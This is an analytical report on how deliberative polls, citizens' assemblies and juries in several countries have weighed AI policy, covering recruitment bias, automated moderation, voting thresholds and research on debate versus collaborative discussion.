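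Agreement that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically fell in every country after the discussions, by 7.1 points in Brazil but only 0.7 in the United States. Spain was the only country where a majority agreed that chatbots would make people less lonely, and only after the discussions.

People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious about the proposals than users were, especially about letting chatbots be offensive. Both groups moved towards each other, and the gaps between them generally narrowed. This suggests that some of the difference between a company's customers and everyone else comes from unfamiliarity rather than lasting disagreement. But part of the narrowing may have come from non-users trying a chatbot between the two questionnaires, rather than from the discussion.

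### The poll on Colorado's AI law

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a poll on legislation, rather than on how a company's chatbot should behave, using the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. It recruited 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67.

Colorado had passed the act in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, most of it applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which make or are a substantial factor in making consequential decisions about a person's education, job, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The act places duties on developers, who build these systems, and on deployers, who use them, such as an employer sorting job applications.

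This division of responsibility is better suited to deliberation than to a short survey. If a rental-screening system unfairly rejects an applicant, the fault may lie in how the developer built it or how the landlord used it. Most people have had no reason to think about which of them should test the system or explain the decision. Participants discussed these legal responsibilities, consumer rights, and the use of AI in workplaces, health care and housing.

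They did so while the law was still open to change. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in March that the law had never taken effect, because of disagreements over how to balance consumer protection with innovation. Legislators had postponed its start from February to June 2026, and a working group the governor had formed had just proposed a revision. In May a new bill had its first hearing. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union and the state's Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, while critics objected that it had been written behind closed doors.

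The poll's small samples limit what legislators could learn from it, especially about Colorado. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50%, that is about 7 points for 202 people and 14 points for the 52 in Colorado. If half of the Colorado participants supported a provision, support among the people they represent could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, so a legislator could not tell whether the provision was popular.

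The margin for a change in opinion is different, because the same people answer twice. It depends on how many people switch in total as well as on the net change. If a share *a* comes to support a provision and a share *b* stops supporting it, the margin for the net change is 1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*). Suppose 12% of participants come to support a provision and 2% stop supporting it, while 5% of the controls move in each direction. The estimated effect is ten points. With the national samples, the margin on that estimate is about 6 points, so the effect is clearly different from zero. With the Colorado samples, the margin is about 12 points, so the same effect could be due to chance.

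Both margins are slightly too narrow, because people in the same discussion group influence one another and their second answers are not fully independent.

Differences between the parties are hard to measure for the same reason. If the national sample included 80 Republicans and 80 Democrats, a gap of less than about 15 points between them could be due to chance. The parties may also have differed little. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a conventional survey from July 2025, found that majorities of both parties supported all three proposed rules for AI programs that make life-impacting decisions. Where both parties already favour regulation, deliberation is more useful for finding out which duties people would still support after hearing their drawbacks.

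### AI agents and the value of a safeguard

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab turned to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. Its *People Shaping AI* describes an Industry-Wide Forum with 503 participants from the United States and India. Six companies with an interest in the answers took part in the project: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

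Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the latter if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries they preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture, as long as the agent asks about it rather than guessing from location or language.

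A yes-or-no vote could not have recorded this condition, which is easy to act on because a developer can simply add an approval step.

It is less clear how much user approval should reassure anyone. A user who can't judge whether a medical recommendation is sound gains little from being able to approve it, and someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Pollsters could test this with more detailed items, such as whether a user's approval is enough or a doctor must also check the recommendation.

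The lab's and Meta's summaries describe these preferences without percentages, so readers can't tell how many participants were open to high-stakes uses. The summaries also don't show whether participants changed their minds during the discussion or rated agents with safeguards more highly from the beginning. In the second case, a well-written ordinary survey would have found the same thing. Readers would need the ratings for each item from both before and after the discussion to tell which happened.

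The time for discussion was short. Gelauff and colleagues report that the organisers assigned 535 people to discussion rooms and scheduled two and a half hours over two sessions. Participants spent a total of 903 hours in the rooms, an average of about an hour and 40 minutes each, including those who left early. With around ten people in a room and one speaking at a time, an equal share of the full schedule would have been at most 15 minutes each. That may be enough to decide whether an agent should ask before it spends money, but it is very little for working out who should pay when the agent makes a mistake.

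Another forum that Meta held with the lab, on AI wearables such as smart glasses, shows why results from two countries should not be merged. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports 319 participants in the United States and, in a companion report, 261 in India, with a control group in each country. *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports strong support in both countries for letting users control what data the devices collect. But the countries differed over who should make the rules. According to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, American participants supported letting workplaces and schools decide how people may use AI glasses there, while Indian participants also strongly supported a role for government.

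The lab has announced a further Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader agenda.

### The automated moderator

Deliberative polls used to bring a few hundred people together for several days and put a trained moderator in every small group. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which hosted the polls on AI described here, works without a venue or human moderators. Gelauff and colleagues count more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025.

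The platform applies the same rules as the lab's human moderators. Their job is to keep the discussion going and give everyone a chance to speak. They must not express opinions, add information, correct false statements or push for agreement.

Most of the moderation needs only simple software. The platform mutes everyone until they click a button to speak. A speaker has 45 seconds by default, and others who want a turn join a queue that the whole group can see. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, usually to report a technical problem or ask for a clarification. When someone has said nothing for about three minutes, the platform shows them an invitation to speak. If the whole room is silent for 20 seconds, it shows everyone the invitation.

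Any participant can call a vote to move to the next topic. The vote passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two votes. If the group goes 20% over the planned time, the platform automatically moves on.

AI plays a smaller part. It transcribes the conversation, estimates whether a contribution is relevant or abusive, and tracks which arguments from the briefing the group has discussed. Some messages to quiet participants quote the argument the group has discussed least. If the software flags a remark as abusive, it asks the other group members for their view and passes the case to a human supervisor, who decides what to do.

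These rules help shy people and restrain talkative ones, but they have drawbacks. In a queue, a reply may come several speakers after the remark it answers, when the conversation has moved on. An argument may also have received little attention because the group found it weak, not because they overlooked it, and the software does not distinguish between these cases. The platform brings the argument up anyway, which keeps the discussion close to the balance the organisers planned, though this may not be the one participants would have reached.

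The rule against correcting false statements is the most debatable. If a participant says that a law already bans automated rejections when it doesn't, the platform will not intervene. The claim stands unless another participant corrects it, the vetted material covers the point, or the group asks the experts. The rule is reasonable, since a moderator who corrects people can easily steer them. But Hackenburg's experiments on persuasion suggest that listeners are poor at spotting false claims, so a lot depends on how well the briefing anticipates participants' mistakes.

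Most of the evidence on whether software can replace a human moderator comes from topics other than AI. Gelauff and colleagues cite a 2023 Finnish trial on drug policy and motoring taxes, in which researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal on agricultural policy mostly produced the same result, despite greater technical difficulties. These trials are good evidence that automated moderation doesn't distort the final poll much, but weaker evidence about the conversations, because two groups can end up with the same opinions after discussions of very different quality.

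Meeting online also costs less and lets people take part who could not travel because of children, illness or work. But some people have no quiet room or reliable connection, and attendance is less predictable. Gelauff and colleagues also admit that they have not managed to reproduce online the understanding that grows during meals and coffee breaks.

### The "AI penalty"

Software that performs well can still put people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this in a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. They described 12 tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as recruiting a balanced group, summarising discussion, checking facts and stopping disruptive behaviour. Each respondent read six descriptions at random, three with a human doing the task and three with AI. After each one, respondents rated their interest in taking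 part and the likely quality of the process, including its fairness and whether they trusted it.

Respondents were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, and they expected lower quality. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It was modest on average, at 0.30 points for interest and 0.29 for quality, or about 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation.

Objections varied by task. People particularly disliked the idea of AI summarising, highlighting and organising arguments or combining opinions, which researchers tend to regard as its most promising uses. They were about as happy with AI as with a human for checking facts. This is probably because summarising determines what happens to someone's contribution, and people want a person to have listened to it. This evidence suggests that Stanford's speaking queue should worry people less than its software for merging the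 groups' questions.

The penalty also depended on people's views of AI. It was greatest among sceptics and small or absent among those who saw large benefits and few risks. This recruitment problem is more serious for a deliberation about AI than for one about pensions or housing, because the people who stay away would be those with the strongest reservations about the subject.

Suppose 60% of the public is worried about AI. If 8% of them accept an invitation to an AI-moderated discussion, compared with 10% of everyone else, the worried will make up about 55% of the participants. Weighting by age and education would not correct this, since the divide that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found isn't by age or education. Organisers could correct it by asking about attitudes to AI in the first survey and including the answers in the quotas or weights.

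The experiment is limited because respondents only read about AI moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that an earlier study found people more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation once they had tried it. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they try AI facilitation, so first impressions still affect who turns up. Attitudes may also have changed since the survey in February 2025.

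In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested a much larger role for AI, in which an agent represents each person and deliberates with the other agents on AI policy. In a study with 746 people, most preferred taking part themselves to being represented by an agent, but they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 82% of the gap in fairness ratings between the single model and taking part directly, and 68% of the gap in satisfaction ratings.

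That is a better result than the AI penalty would suggest. Agents could also discuss many more policies than any person has time for, and consider confidential information that a company or government can't share with the public. But agents instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence. The Stanford platform gives each participant 45 seconds to speak before they go to the back of the queue. A system of agents would need an equivalent rule, or the people who write the most aggressive instructions will have the most say over the policy.

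## Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, members of a citizens' assembly or jury write the proposals that they vote on.

### From the question to the vote

Organisers begin with a question, often called the remit. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), members answer a specific question that involves trade-offs. Lexington, Kentucky, for example, asked an assembly whether to change city council members' pay. Assemblies on AI have worked on much broader questions, which leave members more choice but less time for each topic.

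The organisers then write to thousands of randomly chosen addresses and draw the members from those who volunteer. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in detail the draw for an assembly that this Swiss university centre held in Lausanne. The organisers adjust each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group comes as close as possible to all their targets for age, sex, education and politics at once. About 49% of the Swiss volunteers had a degree, but only 15 of the 40 participants did. A volunteer with a degree therefore had roughly a 17% chance of a seat, compared with 28% for a volunteer without one.

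After hearing from experts, members work in small groups to list the problems that matter most to them, draft recommendations and comment on one another's drafts. The whole assembly then edits the text and votes on each recommendation. Many organisers require a supermajority, such as 80%, so a bare majority cannot overrule the other members.

An assembly's recommendation is a different kind of evidence from the results of a deliberative poll. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes such a poll as gathering reflective opinions on a limited set of options. Because the options stay the same, researchers can compare participants' answers from before and after deliberation. They cannot make that comparison with an assembly's recommendation, because its text did not exist when the assembly began.

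An assembly is also too small to estimate public support with any precision. If 80% of 29 randomly chosen people back a recommendation, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points. An assembly does offer a legislator a worked-out rule and some evidence that people with different backgrounds can accept it.

### Who accepts the invitation

Quotas can correct a skewed pool of volunteers only on the characteristics that organisers measure and use for selection. Suppose they invite 10,000 people, of whom 3,000 follow news about AI closely. If 20% of those 3,000 accept and 6% of the other 7,000 do, there will be 600 volunteers who follow AI news closely and 420 who don't. People who follow AI news closely would then make up 59% of the volunteers but only 30% of the people invited.

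The organisers now draw 40 members with the right mix of ages and education. If people who follow AI closely were more likely to accept the invitation in every age group and at every level of education, the quotas will not correct their overrepresentation. About 24 of the 40 members will follow AI closely, compared with 12 in a representative group.

People interested in AI may support or oppose it. In Snohomish County, Washington, one assembly member told KNKX that she had joined because she was "very against AI", while another was a software engineer who used it every day. An assembly can balance supporters and critics fairly and still include too few people who have hardly thought about AI.

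In Switzerland, the organisers wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 (10%) filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 (2.5%) were willing to give up four days. The organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they knew little about it.

| Share of each group | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| With a degree | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
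| On the right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The draw more than corrected the surplus of graduates and recovered some of the missing right-wing members, though 8.1% of a group this small is only three people. The organisers balanced the group by canton, sex, education, age and politics. They could also have balanced it by attitudes to AI, because every volunteer had already answered questions about their familiarity with AI and their feelings about it. Their report compares volunteers with other respondents on several of the characteristics used for balancing, but not on their views of AI. It describes the members as regular voters in referendums, which suggests they were more politically engaged than other residents.

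Organisers can make it easier for people to take part. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the Snohomish organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. The organisers paid members $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour, and provided childcare.

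The organisers selected 40 residents, but only 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote. Later publicity, including New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, refers to 40 residents deliberating over three weekends. The difference matters because the organisers had balanced the group of 40, and the 11 who did not vote may not have been typical of it.

### French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025

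The EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva wanted to learn from the Swiss assembly what citizens hoped for and feared from AI, and what they thought politicians and the rest of society should do about it. Because the assembly did not have one specific policy question to answer, its members first had to choose the issues. They met over two weekends and did not use AI in their discussions.

On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two national MPs, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed regulation, data security and how far Switzerland should control the technology it relies on. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes technical expertise in Swiss politics. None of the four represented a trade union or artists, although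 the members later made proposals about job losses and copyright.

By the end of the first weekend, the members had discussed the issues in groups, held a preference vote and arrived at eight clusters. On the third day they merged some of these, dropped one as a separate theme and kept five. Five working groups then took one issue each and wrote objectives for it. On the last day the members drafted proposals, debated them together and, where necessary, voted on which to keep. They followed changes to the wording on a large screen.

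These votes served to choose between proposals, and the organisers did not publish a tally for any of them. The members ended with 20 proposals by the organisers' count, some addressed to politicians and some to society at large:

- **The role of the state:** a new federal office for AI and long-term funding for research.
- **Access and education:** public training in the use of AI, help for people who become dependent on it, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people go on meeting in person.
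- **Work:** a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, money for retraining, and changes to unemployment insurance.
- **Traceability:** a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI.
- **Responsible practice:** legislation with an independent audit body, and a federal task force against cybercrime.

The published account describes only what the members agreed on, so a politician who wants to propose the levy on AI providers can't tell whether they supported it by 38 to 2 or by 21 to 19. Proposals like this usually divide people. Some members may have thought the levy would discourage useful technology, or that nobody could prove which job losses were due to AI. The survey beforehand also gives some reason to expect disagreement, since 37% of respondents felt positive about AI's impact on society, 31% negative and 30% neutral.

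The exit questionnaire doesn't fill that gap. The 39 members who completed it rated their satisfaction with the final report at an average of 10.4 out of 11, and none gave a negative rating. A member who lost a vote on the levy could still be very satisfied with a report that was fair to everyone and contained 19 other proposals.

The proposal on research funding raises a different concern, because it names EPFL among the institutions that should receive money. EPFL had convened the assembly, and an EPFL professor had given the main introduction to AI. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not easily tell which speakers had been left out. They may also have favored funding such institutions before the assembly began. In the earlier survey, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology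 companies.

### Snohomish County, spring 2026

The Snohomish County assembly had a narrower subject, the county government's own use of AI. The idea came from news reports that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer emails and to write speeches and policy documents. According to the Everett Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), the county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold the assembly. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran it.

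The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the assembly's question as "How should your local government use AI?" Its earlier announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, says members would consider how the county should use AI to make services "more effective and efficient". Both wordings assume that the county will use AI, but some members arrived wanting it not to. One of them, Hillary Moralez, said at the end that she had hoped to stop everything and now understood that this was not an option.

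The speakers included academics in technology and law, a city councillor who also worked for Dell, a former prime minister of Norway, and Al Hleileh, who runs Civic Marketplace, a procurement company. His company supported Barrett and Greene's article, so the article's praise for the members deserves some caution. Hleileh recalled that the members asked what happens to residents' data when someone buys the company that holds it, and whether they would ever know that an algorithm had influenced a permit decision.

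Members also studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including cameras that read number plates and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. In one exercise, they acted out a call in which somebody having a heart attack reached an automated operator that failed to detect how serious it was. The exercise made a possible failure vivid, but it may also have made it seem more likely than it is, especially as humans still answer emergency calls in the county.

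No county employee addressed the assembly. The county executive's office kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nate Nehring, a councillor who had sponsored it, had suggested sending IT staff. The staff's absence reduced the risk that officials would defend their own systems, but members writing rules for county staff could not ask them which rules were workable.

Members pinned their draft recommendations to the walls, and others added comments on sticky notes. On the last day they edited the texts at their tables and then voted anonymously while a screen showed the running count. Showing the count may have weakened the protection of anonymity, because late voters could see which side was ahead.

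A recommendation needed 80% of the vote to pass. With 29 people voting, that meant 24 votes, so any six people could block it. *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that 35 of more than 50 recommendations passed. KNKX adds that several dozen others received between 50% and 80%, and that the final document listed them separately as having "broad support". If so, the total was probably well over 50, and close to half of the recommendations may have missed the threshold.

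Those that passed would require the county to:

- leave final decisions to humans
- tell residents when they are communicating with an AI system, and when staff have used AI to answer an email
- have an employee check any algorithmic result that harms a resident, and offer a way to appeal
- audit AI systems at intervals that depend on their risk
- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks
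- create a "human oversight board" of independent experts, residents and county employees

The sharpest dispute was about jobs. One recommendation was that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace an entire department or type of position. Some members thought the county couldn't justify paying both for an AI system and for all the employees whose work it did. The recommendation received 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one short of the number needed.

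Members also disagreed over whether staff should disclose their use of AI in emails or stop using it for emails, and the group chose disclosure. Others objected to the limits on what they could discuss. Jessica Rhodes complained that facilitators steered the group away from the environmental effects of data centres, even though the National Civic League had promised discussion of "ethical and environmental considerations". Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, replied that they had to focus on the remit and on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to attach them as an appendix.

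### An Irish jury and a ballot with five answers

In late 2024, IPPOSI, a body that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, ran a citizens' jury on whether Ireland should use AI more in health care. *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes six online sessions with expert speakers and a weekend of drafting in person. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that jurors could cross-examine the experts and that any adult living in Ireland could apply.

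Unlike a mini-public that begins with random invitations, this jury recruited through an open call. More than 500 people expressed interest, 371 completed a detailed application, and the organisers drew 24 of them by lottery to match census figures. Everyone in the lottery had therefore heard about the project and chosen to apply. People who work in health care or live with a long-term illness were probably more likely to do both.

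Jurors voted on each recommendation with one of five answers: "love it", "like it", "live with it", "lament it" or "loathe it". A recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three. With 24 jurors, that meant 20 votes, so a recommendation could pass even if nobody liked it, with 20 jurors choosing "live with it" and four choosing "loathe it".

The scale is a sensible way to find out what people can accept, and lukewarm jurors don't have to choose between yes and no. But the total alone doesn't distinguish enthusiasm from tolerance, so organisers who use this ballot should publish the number of votes for each of the five answers.

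The jury passed 25 recommendations. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that they included a statutory regulator that could issue licences and impose penalties, a separate commissioner to handle public complaints, and contingency plans for when AI systems fail. The jurors' central principle was that AI should work alongside humans and never replace them. iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that the process also produced a minority report.

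### Edinburgh: deliberation without a lottery

On 26 March 2026, the University of Edinburgh held what it called a stakeholder assembly, a day-long discussion about AI with 99 people from government, the National Health Service (NHS), finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* distinguishes this from a citizens' assembly, whose members come from a random sample of the public.

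The participants' professional knowledge affected the result. Participants at several tables pointed out that hospitals share data with researchers but that the findings do not reliably come back to improve patient care. Others noted that it can be hard to establish who is responsible when an AI-assisted clinical decision harms a patient. Few people drawn by lot would have known about the data-sharing problem unless an expert had raised it.

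Many of these participants also worked for institutions with something to gain from AI policy, as did the people who wrote the recommendations. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) states that the university presents the 16 recommendations, which were "shaped by the discussions" but are not a verbatim record. They include long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts, and a permanent citizens' assembly on AI with the university as its partner. Both may be good ideas, and the participants may have supported them strongly, but a reader can't separate what the participants wanted from what the university wanted.

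The Swiss proposal to fund EPFL shows that choosing members by lot doesn't remove this problem. But it does mean that most of the people approving the text would not receive the money. The Swiss members also approved the exact French wording of their proposals, so EPFL could not rewrite them afterwards.

Most Scottish residents had no chance of being selected for the Edinburgh event, so its size does not make its result a better guide to public opinion, even though it had more participants than the other three groups combined. The event is better evidence of what informed institutions could and could not agree on in a day. They did not settle whether the UK needs its own AI infrastructure or how far AI should go in surgery.

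### What the groups asked for

| | Switzerland | Snohomish County | Ireland | Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40, drawn from volunteers | 40 drawn from volunteers, 29 at the final vote | 24, drawn from applicants | 99 stakeholders |
| Meetings | Four days | Three weekends | Online sessions and one weekend | One day |
| How proposals passed | Votes between proposals, no published tallies | 80% in favour | 80% who could at least "live with it" | The university wrote up the discussions |
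| New institutions | Federal AI office, audit body | Human oversight board | Regulator, commissioner | Permanent citizens' assembly |
| Human control | Limits on what AI decides by itself | Humans make final decisions | AI works alongside humans | AI supports clinical judgement |
| Work | Levy on AI providers, retraining | Limit on replacing staff, one vote short | Training for health workers | Investment in skills |

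All four groups wanted humans to keep control of important decisions and wanted some kind of new public body. None asked for a general ban on AI. This agreement across four countries makes it less likely that any one group's conclusions depended on who happened to take part. It is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four groups had experts present and mostly discussed how to use or govern AI rather than whether to have it at all.

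The groups differed most over work, partly because they could ask for different things. A county can decide whether to replace its own staff, but it can't easily tax an AI company or redesign unemployment insurance. The Edinburgh participants, many of whom came from employers and universities, emphasised skills. The Swiss members also wanted skills, but thought companies whose products destroy jobs should pay something towards the cost.

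### What a high vote means

New America describes the 35 Snohomish recommendations as approved "with strong consensus". This partly reflects the rule that a recommendation needed 80% support to pass, which guaranteed broad support for those that passed, however divided the members were about the rest. Several dozen others received between 50% and 80%, so the members disagreed about a good deal.

A recommendation's wording also affects how many votes it gets. The only Snohomish recommendation with unanimous support was that the county should weigh matters such as the scale of the problem and the tool's accuracy, and use AI only where it is the best solution. Members can vote for that whether they think AI is usually the best solution or almost never is. Another recommendation, that the county should consider the effects on its budget, is difficult to oppose and got over 95% support.

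But vagueness can't explain all the high votes, because two specific recommendations also received over 95%. One requires an employee to check any harmful algorithmic result, and the other requires an immediate and obvious notice that a resident is dealing with AI. With 29 people voting, at most one person voted against each. Both recommendations tell the county to do something that takes time or money. A resident could also find out a year later whether the county had done it, which is a useful test of whether a recommendation is specific enough for the vote on it to mean much.

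Drafting can remove a disagreement from a proposal before anyone votes on it. In the Snohomish dispute over whether to drop an AI system at an error rate of 15% or 5%, suppose that 12 of the 29 members want a limit of 5% but would accept 15%, ten want 15%, and seven want a limit but would let auditors choose the number. A proposal for 5% would get 12 votes and fail. A proposal for 15% would get 22 votes, or 76%, which is still below the threshold for passing. A proposal that the county should "set a limit on errors" would get all 29 votes, because it leaves out the number, which was the only thing the members disagreed about.

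A high threshold encourages this kind of editing, and so does the general aim of the exercise. One Snohomish facilitator said it "really forces them to find compromise". Compromise can improve a rule, for instance when a critic's objection leads to a right of appeal. It can also lead members to avoid the hardest question, and there is experimental evidence that looking for common ground can weaken critical thinking.

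Members may also have agreed before they met. In the Swiss survey, which people answered at home before any deliberation, 90% said that AI systems should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine. That survey was in another country, but it suggests that almost any group of residents would have supported the Snohomish recommendation on disclosure. The assembly contributed by turning a popular idea into a specific duty for the county.

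The narrow defeat of the recommendation on replacing staff is better evidence of considered judgement than any of the near-unanimous votes. Protecting jobs from AI is easy to support, and most members did, but they had discussed its cost at length and at least a few were unwilling to commit the county to it. A group approving whatever sounded good would probably have passed the recommendation.

Organisers could distinguish between these explanations better at modest cost. They could have members vote on the rival versions of a disputed rule, such as the limits of 5% and 15%, and publish every count. They could also send the finished recommendations to a random sample of residents who had not taken part. If 95% of the members and 93% of the other residents supported a recommendation, deliberation would have added little to its popularity. If only 60% of the other residents supported it, probably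 either the members' experience had made a difference or the people who volunteered had been unusual from the start. Asking both groups about their interest in AI and their views on the main issues before the assembly began would help to tell which.

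## What debating does to reasoning, compared with other ways of talking

Assembly facilitators encourage members to find wording that most of them can accept, while a stage debate rewards speakers for attacking the other side. Either format may affect how carefully people think, as well as what they decide. Researchers study this by giving people the same subject but different instructions for discussing it. In the contestatory mode, people answer a position opposed to their own. In the collaborative mode, they look for common ground, and in the open mode, they say what they think. The main experiments concern pandemic rules, voting rights, party politics and business strategy, so applying their results to AI policy takes some guesswork.

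### Manin's case for organised opposition

The political theorist Bernard Manin thought that the designers of deliberative polls and citizens' juries had put discussion at the centre and forgotten an older method, in which speakers argue for and against a proposal before an assembly decides. Manin (2017), in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, argues for bringing it back:

1. Criticism improves decisions, because it exposes false beliefs, faulty logic and objectionable moral choices.
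2. The freedom to criticise doesn't guarantee that anyone will. People want others to like them, so they keep quiet about their doubts when they sense which way a group is leaning.
3. A diverse group doesn't guarantee criticism either. If all its members fear the same danger, they will find different reasons for the same measure.
4. When somebody does raise an objection, the others may not take it in. People tend to read new evidence as support for what they already believe, and groups do so even more than individuals. Groups also spend most of their time on information that every member already had.
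5. Organisers should therefore arrange for people to hear opposing arguments, and not wait for discussion to produce them.

An assembly on AI could easily fit this description. Almost everyone in the Swiss survey already wanted AI systems to tell users they are dealing with a machine. A nurse, a teacher and a programmer could each give a different reason for this rule without anyone asking whether people would soon stop reading the notices.

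In Manin's historical examples, someone is assigned to argue against a proposal. When the Athenians considered replacing a law, they elected five citizens to defend the existing one. The Catholic Church required a "devil's advocate" to argue against making someone a saint, even if nobody present had doubts.

Manin supports one of these steps with a well-known experiment that also casts doubt on debate. Psychologists gave the same studies of the death penalty to its supporters and its opponents, and each group became more convinced that it had been right. Manin cites this to show that people don't absorb contrary evidence just because it is available. An audience that hears both sides of a debate is in much the same position as those readers. Manin answers that organisers must draw special attention to the arguments that go against people's existing beliefs, for example by highlighting them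 in a document. An ordinary stage debate instead gives the two sides equal time, so listeners with a firm opinion spend half of it hearing arguments they already agree with.

Manin also has reasons for wanting debates that don't depend on their improving how people reason. A debate brings together opinions that might otherwise circulate in separate groups, and it turns a complicated problem into a choice people can understand. It also shows respect for those who lose the vote, because they have at least heard why the majority disagrees with them.

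### Defensiveness and missing options

Being challenged can make people defend an opinion when they ought to examine it. In *What Motivates Reasoning?*, Groenendyk and Krupnikov (2021) found that simply labelling information "political" made people want to argue against it, which drove opinions further apart. They propose that people pursue whatever goal a situation suggests, so they try to win when it feels like a debate and try to reach agreement when it feels like deliberation.

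Groenendyk and Krupnikov tested this in three experiments. They first asked people what came to mind when they read one of six words, including "politics", "debate" and "deliberation". People associated "politics" and "debate" with conflict, but not "deliberation". In the second experiment, participants read policy statements under one of three labels. They argued against statements that conflicted with their views if the label described the statements as political or as something they might disagree with, but not if it described them only as "additional" information.

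In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants about an invented study that linked open-mindedness with success in life. These participants worked harder at considering opposing information with an open mind, but they got no better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Facilitators could likewise make a group more receptive without improving its judgment of arguments. The three experiments support the idea that expecting a fight makes people defensive, but they don't show what happens in a real debate, because nobody in them took part in a debate or a deliberation.

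Manin's preferred format partly avoids the problem. Speakers in the ancient assemblies tried to convince the audience, not one another, so a listener could change sides without admitting defeat in front of an opponent. The danger is greater when people have to argue for their own views, as members of citizens' assemblies do.

Debating with two fixed sides can also make compatible options look like alternatives. Suppose a government is considering four measures on AI: compulsory testing, liability for harm, disclosure notices and a complaints office. It can adopt any combination, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible packages, including the one with no measures. A debate on whether to rely on testing or liability compares two of the 16 and leaves out every package that contains both.

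Manin concedes that debate is "by nature reductive", but considers this simplicity an advantage for ordinary citizens. He also suggests arguing for and against each proposal in turn as a remedy. Four separate debates would cover all 16 packages as long as people can judge each measure independently, which they can't always do. For example, someone who wants compulsory testing only if there is no liability rule can't vote on testing without guessing how the vote on liability will go.

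### The German and Austrian experiments

The survey experiments on pandemic policy by Stocker, Bächtiger and colleagues compare the three modes directly. The first took place in Germany in March 2021, and 2,132 people completed it. They placed themselves on a scale from 1, for protecting civil liberties, to 10, for protecting health. The researchers then randomly divided them into five groups of about 426:

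- A placebo group read a general text about the pandemic.
- An information-only group read balanced arguments for health and for liberty.
- A contestatory group read the same arguments. An automated moderator then confronted each person with a counter-argument to their own stated position and asked for a response.
- A collaborative group read the arguments, and the moderator asked them to look for common ground between the two positions.
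- An open group read the arguments, and the moderator simply asked them to say something about the topic.

People in the last three groups each wrote one short reply. Everyone then marked their position on the scale again and could see their earlier answer as they did so.

Two people independently coded every reply, scoring its justification from 0 to 3. A reply scored 0 if it gave no reason, 1 if its reason was only loosely connected to its conclusion, 2 if it had at least one complete link between a reason and a conclusion, and 3 if it had several well-developed arguments. On AI, "test it first because it's dangerous" would probably score 1, and "test it first, because a bank can reject thousands of people before anyone notices a fault" would probably score 2. The scale measures how well an argument connects its reasons to its conclusion, so an argument built on a false claim could still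 score highly. The coders also recorded whether each reply made a constructive proposal, meaning a concrete suggestion for reconciling the two sides or dealing with the pandemic.

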